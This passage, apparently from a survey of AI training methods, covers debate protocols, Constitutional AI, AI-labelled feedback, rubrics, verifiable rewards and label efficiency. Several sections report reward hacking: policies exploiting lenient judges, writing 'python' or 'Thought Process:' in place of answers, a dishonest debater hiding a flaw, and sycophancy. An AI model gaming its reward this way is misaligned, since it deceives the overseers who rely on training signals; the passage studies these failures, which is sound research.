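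A human judgement can take much longer than reading a bit, though. Checking a gate is mechanical, but checking one step of a legal argument may take an hour, and the result does not shorten such judgements. It also assumes that both debaters are all-powerful and so never overlook a mistake.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters overlook mistakes, and a dishonest opponent can exploit this. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people in front of human judges and described arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments and had no remedy for them. They thought the problem might also limit iterated amplification.

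The standard example uses a large number x that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into three ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. One of these three claims about the ranges must be false. The honest debater knows this but can only guess which range to challenge. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into three smaller ones, and so on.

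After five rounds there are 243 small ranges. If nothing indicates where the factor is, the honest debater has a 1 in 243 chance of ending up in the right one. In any other range, the judge checks a true claim and the liar wins. A developer would have to run about 243 debates on average to see the liar lose once, and until then training would reward the lie.

Amplification can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a person asks X about each of the 243 ranges, and X always answers that there is no factor. X is wrong about only one range, so it is right 99.6% of the time, but when she combines the answers she wrongly concludes that the number x is prime. Checking individual answers, however carefully, is unlikely to help her, because she has only a small chance of picking the wrong one.

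The 2023 protocol avoids this by having one debater write out the entire argument so that the opponent can search every step. That brings back the problem of arguments too long to write out. Splitting the argument into parts and following only one branch avoids that problem but lets a dishonest debater hide the flaw.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In prover–estimator debate, the first debater, the prover, still divides the problem into subclaims. The second, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability, so an honest opponent doesn't have to choose one to attack. The prover then chooses a subclaim whose probability it says is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and in the last round a person's judgement shows whether the probability was off in the direction the prover said.

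For the number x, the estimator can assign each of the three claims a 2/3 chance of being true, with exactly one of them false. This is consistent with its estimate that x is not prime, and it doesn't require finding the factor. After five rounds, the estimator gives each small range a 242/243 chance of containing no factor. If the prover claims that this is too low, it gains 1/243 of a point 242 times out of 243 and loses 242/243 of a point the other time, so its average gain is zero. The prover hasn't found the factor either, so it can't do better, and it gets no reward for claiming that x is prime.

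An honest prover has the correct answers to its own subclaims. If the estimator gives a true subclaim a low probability, the prover can pick that subclaim and continue the debate on it until a person confirms it. The estimator might give false probabilities in early rounds and accurate ones later, so the possible rewards grow each round so that catching the inconsistency late earns the prover more than it lost in all the earlier rounds.

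The method works well only if small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If the conclusion requires three subclaims to all be true, ρ is 3. If it follows the majority of the three and they all agree, ρ is 1.5, because at least two have to change to reverse it.

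Their example is a review of drug trials in which two-thirds of the studies favour the drug. The verdict changes only if a quarter of the favourable studies turn out to be wrong, so ρ is 4 even if there are hundreds of studies.

The number of debates a developer needs before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is 243 if all three subclaims must be true, which is no better than guessing, and about 8 under the majority rule. Stability therefore determines how many human judgements the method saves. The same two trees also gave very different results for amplification.

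The estimator can defeat an unstable argument, even a correct one, by slightly doubting many of its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the judge can't tell such an argument from an obfuscated one. The stability requirement rules out long mathematical proofs, because one wrong step invalidates the proof. The researchers suggest that software could check the mathematical parts, leaving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

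The guarantee has other limits:

- It holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.
- The estimator's computing cost contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten.
- The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists by building one with access to the correct answers. In practice, training would have to find it without them.
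- Mistakes that most human judges share remain unsolved, as does the possibility that debaters hide information in the subclaims.

The first version of the proof also contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects. The paper does not test the protocol on real models.

Another line of research drops the second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols for procedures that include human judgements, in which a single model proves its answer to a judge. This would at least remove the need to train an honest opponent. The earlier theory of debate relied on competition because the best-known theorems about proofs by a single untrusted party fail when human judgements are involved.

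### Tests with human judges

Theorems can't show whether people judge debates well. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), researchers chose ten scientific topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each topic they wrote ten narrower questions, each with a correct and an incorrect statement for the debaters to defend. Some judges started with a true view of the general topic and others with a false one. The analysis covers 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by language models. Debate led people to correct their judgements, but the weaker models did not correct theirs.

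*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result for debate with model judges, on questions whose answers researchers can check. It compares debate with showing the judge only the answer and with consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer. In earlier experiments, debate often beat consultancy when the debaters could quote a passage that the judge couldn't see. The advantage was smaller in mathematics, programming and logic, where a judge may see all the evidence and still not follow the reasoning.

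The two results don't necessarily conflict, because recognising a correct answer to a checkable question is different from giving up a false belief about an unfamiliar subject. The second is closer to what a human supervisor would face. But if people and weaker models respond differently to debate, experiments with cheap model judges may be a poor guide to how debate would work with people. Researchers would then need to collect many more than 507 human decisions to find out how much human time debate can save.

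## Replacing human labels with AI labels, written principles and checkable answers

Debate still requires a person to judge at least one step of the argument, but many developers now train models without asking people to judge individual outputs. They state what they want once, as written principles, a checklist or a computer program, and a machine applies it to every output. The machine can label the policy's newest outputs as fast as they appear, which avoids the problem of stale labels. People still have to write the principles, checklists and programs, and check that the machine applies them correctly.

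### Sixteen principles instead of 180,000 labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot at Anthropic to avoid harmful answers without any human labels of harm. They started with a model that human comparisons had already taught to be helpful, even with harmful requests, and wrote 16 principles for it to follow. In the first stage, the system learns from its own corrections:

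1. The helpful model answers a prompt meant to provoke harmful advice, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi.
2. It criticises its answer according to a randomly chosen principle, then rewrites the answer.
3. It repeats the second step with newly drawn principles, for four rewrites in total.
4. A language model without this earlier training learns from the rewritten answers.

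The second stage is RLHF with AI feedback, in which a model labels the answers instead of a person. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each prompt. Another model compares them using a principle, such as choosing the answer a wise, ethical and polite person would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become the label. Bai and colleagues trained the reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Having people label harm instead would have cost about $190,000, at two minutes per comparison and $31 an hour.

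Crowd workers rated the resulting chatbot as less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm, and it almost never gave evasive replies. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the workers who supplied the human labels had often rewarded evasive answers, while those in the final test were told to prefer answers that explained their objections. The chatbot trained on the older labels was therefore trained toward a goal that Anthropic no longer had. This also shows an advantage of written principles, since a developer whose goals change can edit the principles instead of buying new labels.

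Sixteen sentences of principles contain far less information than 182,831 human choices. The model that applies them supplies most of the rest, because it has learned from human writing what people usually mean by "ethical" and "polite". The method therefore depends on how well the model interprets the principles. In a test on 438 comparisons, about half of them written to be harder than an earlier set, larger models identified the better answer more often. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

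Each principle determined about 11,400 labels on average, so a badly worded one biases thousands of labels in the same direction, while a human rater who misunderstands her instructions spoils only her own. With too much training, the chatbot became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreactions seemed to help. Drawing on all 16 principles also gave a more robust reward model than using the same one for every label.

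### Labels for six cents

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) directly compared human labels with the AI labels used in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The AI labeller was PaLM 2 L, a large Google language model. It read a text and two summaries, reasoned about their quality, and gave a probability that each was better. The researchers repeated this with the summaries in reverse order and averaged the results, because the model chose the summary in the same position both times in 18% of pairs. The smallest version of PaLM 2 did so in 56%.

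People preferred summaries from a policy trained on AI labels to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. On prompts that invited harmful answers, people judged 88% of the answers harmless after training on AI labels and 76% after training on human labels. Both methods made the summaries longer, which people tend to like. Correcting for length reduced the summary preferences to 59% and 61%, still about equal.

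Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, at 2023 prices. Labelling their dataset of 92,000 pairs of summaries would then cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with human raters. The estimate leaves out the cost of training raters and of setting up the AI labeller.

The AI labels agreed with human choices on 78% of the summary pairs, slightly above the 73% to 77% agreement between people. This comparison is biased in the model's favour, because the model was tested only on pairs where the human annotator had felt confident. On helpfulness, its best agreement with human choices was about 69%. Reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels on all three tasks, yet the policies trained with them were no worse. Lee and colleagues concluded that a reward model's accuracy may not show how useful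 it is for training.

In another experiment, a small model scored its own answers from 1 to 10 throughout training, with no separate reward model. People preferred the trained model's conversation to the original model's 66% of the time, although no person or stronger model supplied labels during this training. Such improvement is possible if judging an answer is easier than writing one, as in Swamy's account of reward models. People still wrote the judge's instructions and did the final evaluation.

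AI labels are now common in the training of open models. Melikidze and colleagues list Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 among the models trained on pairs that an AI judge scored. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used the method that needs no judge and always labels a large model's answer as better than a small one's.

### A checklist for each question

General principles can't specify what a good answer to a particular question should contain. A rubric can, because it is a checklist for a single prompt. Suppose a patient asks about a blood test that shows low iron. A rubric might look like this:

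| Criterion | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| States that the iron level is low | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains that finding the cause takes more tests | Important | 0.7 |
| Explains any medical terms | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids naming a cause that the test can't show | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. An answer that meets all but the second gets 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave these weights to the four levels of importance in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall.

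Their judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the policy had 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained the policy on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| How the policy learned | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge, no guidance | 23.9% |
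| AI judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

A model given a good reference answer could write rubrics about as useful as those of physicians. Without the reference answer, the score fell by about 4 points. Experts may therefore be able to spend their time on reference answers and leave the rubrics to a model. The rubrics do have to be specific to each prompt, because a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse.

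Using a rubric could cost much less than having an expert judge every answer. Suppose a doctor paid $180 an hour spends three hours writing a rubric for one prompt, which costs $540. If training goes through the prompts five times and the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt every time, the judge uses that rubric to score 80 answers, at $6.75 each plus the cost of running the judge. If the doctor spent half an hour judging each answer herself, each would cost $90.

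### When the judge is too generous

GPT-4o-mini scored the answers in both the training and the evaluation of Gunjal and colleagues' policies, so part of the improvement may have come from learning what it would accept. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this possibility with a panel of three stronger models from different companies. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit and calculated

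exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training. By the end, the whole panel judged most of what the policy had apparently just learned to be wrong. The policy's HealthBench score rose until step 200 and had lost a quarter of that gain by step 450, while the judge's scores kept rising. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still improving at the end of training.

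The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. They credited answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted statements that were only roughly on the right subject. In the iron example, a careless judge might give credit for explaining medical terms when the answer explains only one of them.

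Even the better judge couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. A panel of strong models preferred the trained policy's answers when given the rubrics, but preferred the starting model's answers without them. The trained policy covered more of the listed points, but its answers were less accurate, less concise and worse overall. This is probably because most criteria reward an answer for mentioning something and few penalise false claims, so the policy learns to make more claims, even if some are false. This evidence is only correlational, and the panel consisted of models, although it agreed with human graders about as much as they agreed with each other.

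Different reward signals can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with answer checks for closed ones worked better than using either alone.

### Checking against a known answer

A mathematics problem with a known solution can be graded without judging style or completeness. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the policy's final answer with an answer key, or runs the policy's code on a set of tests. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 popularised the method, and most open reasoning models now use it.

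The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the policy attempt each problem several times. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0. The training signal for each attempt is then

advantage = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. The algorithm makes the correct attempts more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all are incorrect, the policy learns nothing from that problem. Developers can use a single answer key to label any number of attempts, but they still need a supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard.

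They also need correct answers and good tests. The survey reports that reference solutions were wrong for 11% of HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems. About 20% of the labels were wrong in PRM800K, the dataset of 800,000 human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Answer checkers often reject correct answers in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Program tests more often accept wrong programs. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, researchers found a patch known to be wrong that still passed.

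A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether the statement expresses the intended problem.

### Why one bad rule can do more damage than many bad labels

If a checker's mistakes are random, they mainly slow the policy down. In a simple model from the survey, the training signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers it accepts) − (share of correct answers it rejects)

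A checker that accepts 75% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones has J = 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.7. Learning stops at J = 0 and goes in the wrong direction below that. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives J = 0.2. The model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. The formula is only a rough guide, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, which gives a higher J of 0.4.

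A consistent mistake that the policy can exploit is far worse. When a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy on simple arithmetic problems fell from 85.6% to 0.6% because the policy learned to write "python" instead of solving them. Some AI judges have similar weaknesses. In another experiment, the judge tended to approve answers that opened with a phrase introducing reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as just "Thought Process:".

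A mistake like this can do more damage than its initial error rate suggests. If only one answer in a thousand contains the magic word at first, an audit of a few hundred answers could easily miss the problem, but training makes those answers more common because they always receive the reward. Human raters share some mistakes too, and policies learn to exploit them, as happened with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. But an odd phrase that fools a single checker every time would rarely fool every human rater.

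Developers therefore gain consistency but lose some protection. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to study the problem by planting biases in an AI judge and observing how a model learns to exploit them during training. In open-ended tasks, the resulting tricks include flattery, self-praise and unnecessary length, which are harder to notice than a stray word such as "python".

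### Buying a fifth of the answers

Answer keys are hard to get for new problems, so some researchers let the model produce them. The model attempts each problem several times, and its most common answer serves as the key. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that this works for a while and then collapses. Some majority answers are wrong, and training on them makes them more common, so the next round of keys is worse.

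Wang and colleagues therefore looked for the problems where a true answer would help most. They measured the distance between the advantages calculated from the majority answer and those calculated from the true one. Suppose four of eight attempts give 12, two give 15, and the other two give different answers. If the majority answer, 12, is correct, the distance is zero, and buying the true answer would waste money. If none of the attempts is correct, the distance is about 2.8, and the true answer only keeps the policy from learning to answer 12. If 15 is correct, the distance is about 5.0, because the true answer also lets the policy learn from the two attempts that gave it.

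The system can't calculate this distance before it has the correct answer, so it predicts the distance from information such as the spread of answers and their lengths. It uses the majority answer for some problems, obtains the correct answer for 20% of all problems, and drops the rest. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
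|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true answers, chosen at random, and majority answers for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true answers, chosen by the new method | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true answers | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

With a fifth of the true answers, the new method achieved 85% to 95% of the improvement that came from using all of them. Using a randomly chosen fifth did no better overall than using none, because the wrong majority answers on the other problems still pushed the policy toward wrong answers. The true answers were already available in a public dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how long people would take to produce new ones.

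### How well AI judges agree with experts

Where there is no answer key, the quality of an AI judge's labels depends on its judgement. *RouterWorld* (2026) compares an AI judge with six experts on questions that mostly have clear answers, and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) does so for proposed scientific laws. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) covers emotional support, and *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) covers what chatbots do when users disagree with them. The table gives kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. Where it shows a range, the judges rated several qualities separately.

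| What they judged | AI judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to mostly clear-cut questions | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Proposed scientific laws | 0.77–0.84 | 0.62–0.91 |
| Emotional support | 0.63–0.72 | 0.40–0.80 |
| What became of a chatbot's claim after a user disagreed | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The AI judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and both kinds of agreement were lower on less clear-cut questions. For emotional support, ordinary raters' agreement with the experts was only 0.41 to 0.53, so a developer might do better with an AI judge than with ordinary raters. On these measures, AI judges are good enough to replace many of the cheap human labels that developers used to buy.

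However, similar kappas can hide different mistakes. In the study of user disagreement, the AI judge often failed on cases that people found clear. Annotators chose among four descriptions of what happened to the claim, and when both humans chose the same one, the judge matched them only 45% of the time.

An AI judge's measured agreement with experts also depends on whether it has to match one expert or most of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 studies with agreement rates of 66% to 96% and a median of 83%. In one of them, the judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. On harder material, experts may agree with each other little more often than chance. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts comparing automatically written research reports agreed with each other 58% of the time, while an AI judge agreed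 with them 68% of the time. There were only ten pairs of reports, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Most of these rates were measured on a fixed set of outputs, while a judge used in training scores outputs from a policy that keeps changing. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, an AI judge without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger models. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest.

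AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent judges would. The survey cites a measurement in which nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. If nine judges were each wrong 16% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The nine models and the policy they judge probably learned from much of the same text, so all nine may miss a mistake that the policy is prone to make.

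Paying people doesn't guarantee an independent opinion either. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used a language model when asked to summarise medical abstracts. The share could be lower among raters, because choosing between two answers gives people less reason to use a chatbot than writing a summary does. It could also have risen since 2023, as chatbots have become better and more familiar. If many raters do use chatbots, developers are paying people for labels that AI produced, and AI judges will appear to agree with people more than they do.

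### What remains scarce

These methods nearly end the shortage of human feedback for tasks that people already judge quickly and well. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, AI labels matched human ones at less than a tenth of the price, and developers now routinely train open models on them. For mathematics and programming, one answer key or set of tests replaces any number of preference labels. The remaining human work is mostly writing and correcting instructions, problems and tests, much of which other developers can reuse.

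For tasks that need expert judgement, people also have to audit the AI judge. To measure a judge's agreement with doctors to within 5 percentage points when the true rate is about 83%, a developer needs around 217 expert judgements, which would cost about $20,000 at $90 each. This is much cheaper than having doctors label everything, and the cost is the same whether the judge labels ten thousand answers or ten million. But the policy may start to exploit a new weakness in the judge at any point in training, and repeating the audit every 25 steps of a 450-step run would cost about $350,000.

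Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how much less probable those answers were for the same policy without the rubric. This gap shrank as the policy learned what the rubric asked for. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores peaked. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training or call in experts, although it can't reveal anything the rubric leaves out.

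Each audit also has to produce reliable expert labels. *Thomson* (2026) describes a procedure in which experts first label a small batch of deliberately difficult cases, compare their disagreements, and refer any they can't resolve to another expert. This is slow, and an AI judge can't replace the experts because their labels are used to check whether the judge is right.

These substitutes help least where nobody can reliably recognise a good answer. The design of a city's transit system has no answer key, and an expert who writes a rubric for it may leave out the most important consideration. A model can write the rubric from a reference answer, but someone has to know that the reference answer is good. An AI judge may notice flaws that the expert misses, or it may share the designer's blind spots, and the same expert can't tell which by auditing it. Weak-to-strong generalisation and debate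 are attempts to supervise such tasks, but both still need to be tested against human judgements that are hard to obtain.

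## What changes when learners need fewer examples

Written principles and rubrics save human labels because the model that applies them has already learned what their words mean. That earlier learning also helps when a model learns from labels. Suppose a model already represents 1,000 ideas of what makes a poem good, and one of them matches a particular editor's taste. Identifying that idea takes at least 28 of the editor's comparisons, the same minimum as for finding the best of 1,000 answers. With a million ideas, the minimum only doubles to 56. An untrained network would first have to learn what rhythm and imagery are from the editor's choices, which could take many thousands of comparisons.

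### Pretraining as a substitute for labels

Language models get most of this knowledge from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Developers then train them further on a smaller, specialised dataset, which they call fine-tuning. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much specialised data the pretraining replaces. They trained models to predict code in the programming language Python, some from scratch and some after pretraining on ordinary text. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to do as well from scratch. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

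D_T = k(D_F)^α N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python in the fine-tuning data, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D_T is the amount of additional Python that pretraining replaced. For pretraining on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 140 million characters, or 475 times the fine-tuning data. The measured curves show a ratio of about 1,000 for this case, so the formula is only a rough guide. Pretraining on related material replaces more data. When half of the pretraining data was code in other languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, which makes D_T about four times as large in this example.

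Because α is small, extra Python added little to D_T. Ten times as much Python raised D_T by a factor of 1.5, while a model ten times as large raised it by a factor of 2.4. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that making the model ten times larger was worth about as much as collecting a hundred times more Python.

These experiments involved only text prediction, not human judgements, and Hernandez and colleagues didn't know whether the formula would hold for other kinds of training. They suggested that similar measurements could help developers decide whether to buy more of an expensive kind of data, such as people's preferences between summaries. They also found that pretraining made small models worse when Python was plentiful, possibly because it left them less able to adapt.

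### How few labels current models need

Developers still buy a lot of comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical reward model dataset as 100,000 to 500,000 comparisons at $2 to $5 each, for a total of $200,000 to $2.5 million.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, used only 70 comparisons. For each pair of answers, a language model wrote criteria to explain the recorded choice. It then checked whether a judge following these criteria would choose the same answer, and revised them if not. The software selected a varied set without near-duplicates, leaving about 60 criteria under five headings.

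With this rubric, the language model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, a test of how well a judge recognises the better answer. A reward model trained on 26 million comparisons, about 370,000 times as many as the 70 used for the rubric, scored 78.2%. This ratio overstates how much the 70 comparisons contributed, because the rubric raised Qwen3-8B's score by about 6.5 points, from around 74%. The model's earlier training as an assistant had probably drawn on a great many human and AI judgements.

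Some methods use no human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label its own training data. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others. It also penalises contradictions, such as labelling answer A better than B and B better than A. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or changes one label at a time, and usually keeps changes that improve the overall score.

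Models trained on these labels recognised valid solutions to mathematics problems and rejected common misconceptions as well as models trained on correct labels. They were better at choosing the more helpful and harmless answer than models trained on labels from individual crowd workers. Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, also used the method to label 5,000 comparisons and train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from a reward model developed for Claude 4 Opus, so any mistakes in that model affect the comparison.

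Wen and colleagues also built a task on which the method had to fail. In every pair of poems, the "better" one was the one that contained the word "sun". The algorithm did no better than guessing, because nothing in the poems indicated that anyone had this preference. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for both the successes and this failure. The pretrained model acts as a prior, a set of expectations held before seeing any labels, and the search favours labels that fit them. A developer therefore still needs labels for whatever the model could not have guessed, such as an unusual taste or a new company rule, though a few dozen might be enough.

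Training on a single problem can be enough to improve a model's mathematical reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a model trained on one carefully chosen problem performed about as well as one trained on 1,200. In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a single problem that improved reasoning in several subjects more than larger datasets did. One problem can't teach a model mathematics, so the training must mostly have drawn out ability the model already had. The first experiment also took a lot of computing, because the model practised on the same problem for more than a thousand training steps. Both methods used answers that a program can check, so the results are weak evidence of how many human judgements a developer would need to train a model to write essays.

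Savings for conventional reward models have been much smaller. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a method that also learns how strong each preference is, using agreement between annotators as a guide. It needed about 30% fewer pairs to match a standard reward model. But measuring agreement requires several people to judge each pair, so the method may not have saved any human time.

### What fills the gaps between labels

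When a developer uses fewer labels, more of the reward model's behaviour comes from its pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, with the same comparisons and settings. Each reward model then scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

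Reward models based on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those based on Llama gave them to words about personal achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The pretrained models already differed in this way. The difference shrank as Christian and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000, and they concluded that reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. In two reward models that other researchers had trained by a different method, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons.

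With only 70 comparisons, a preference for love over freedom would come almost entirely from the pretrained model. A developer who saves money on labels this way leaves more decisions about values to whoever chose the pretraining data. The evidence comes mainly from one-word answers, and the reward models in the training experiments had only 2 or 3 billion parameters. Comparisons that addressed the preference directly might remove it much faster, but the developer would first have to know it existed.

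### Fewer labels, with more time for each

Some alignment researchers think people will often be able to judge any one of an AI system's actions, given enough time, but the system will take too many actions for them to judge each one. They expect this problem to be more common than the one often assumed in discussions of scalable oversight, where the actions are too subtle for anyone to judge. For example, an AI system that fixes bugs might submit thousands of changes to a program. To judge one properly, a reviewer has to understand the relevant code, the purpose of the change and the tests the system ran, and check that the change doesn't introduce a security hole. With a day to review it, she could find a well-hidden flaw that she would probably miss in five minutes.

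At $120 an hour, $100,000 pays for about 50,000 minutes of a software engineer's time. That allows 5 minutes to review each of 10,000 code changes, 50 minutes for each of 1,000, or more than 8 hours for each of 100. A developer who needs 10,000 labels for training has to accept hurried reviews, but if the learner needed only 100, she could buy reviews thorough enough to find hidden flaws.

A toy model, invented for illustration and not taken from any study, shows how far the developer should go in this direction. Suppose

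error = A/n + K/c, with nc = B

Here n is the number of labels, c is the cost of each and B is the budget. A measures how many labels the learner needs, and K measures how much error remains when labels are cheap. The term K/c represents the mistakes that hurried raters share, since random mistakes would average out as n grows. Replacing n with B/c gives an error of Ac/B + K/c. This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

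c* = √(KB/A) and n* = √(AB/K)

If the learner improves so that A falls to a hundredth of its old value, the developer should buy a tenth as many labels (n*) and pay ten times as much for each (c*). The table uses a budget of $100,000 and K = 1.

| Learner and purchase | Labels | Cost per label | Error from too few labels | Error from poor labels | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old learner (A = 1,000), best purchase | 10,000 | $10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
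| Better learner (A = 10), same purchase | 10,000 | $10 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| Better learner (A = 10), best purchase | 1,000 | $100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

A developer who keeps buying the same labels can at most halve the error, while one who switches to better labels can cut it to a tenth. The better learner could also match the old result for $1,000, with 100 labels at $10 each. Any other improvement that reduces A has a similar effect. For example, if a rule for selecting questions cut A tenfold, the best choice would be to buy about a third as many labels at about three times the price each.

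Some error remains however much the developer spends, perhaps because the task is too hard for any rater. Adding a constant error of 0.05 to the model doesn't change the best purchase, but it raises the total error to 0.25 for the old learner and 0.07 for the better one. The error that spending can't remove is then a fifth of the old learner's total and about 70% of the better learner's.

These formulas simplify how learning works. In the reward-model experiments by Aouad and colleagues, extra labels helped far less than the term A/n implies. Label quality may also improve in jumps as review time increases. A reviewer might learn nothing from the first two hours with a complicated program and find the flaw in the third, so a label that takes half as long could be worth almost nothing. The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact factor of ten, and is consistent with Mallen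 and Belrose's finding that larger models needed fewer correct labels.

Longer judgements also cause delays. Hiring more people gets a developer more reviews each day but doesn't shorten each review. Google DeepMind's information-directed method updated the reward model after every 64 choices, so 20,000 labels would take about 310 rounds. If 64 people worked at the same time, those rounds would take about 10 hours in total with two-minute judgements and 39 days with three-hour ones. A tenth as many labels would cut the 39 days to about four. While waiting for labels, the developer has to either pause training or let the policy change before the labels on its earlier outputs arrive.

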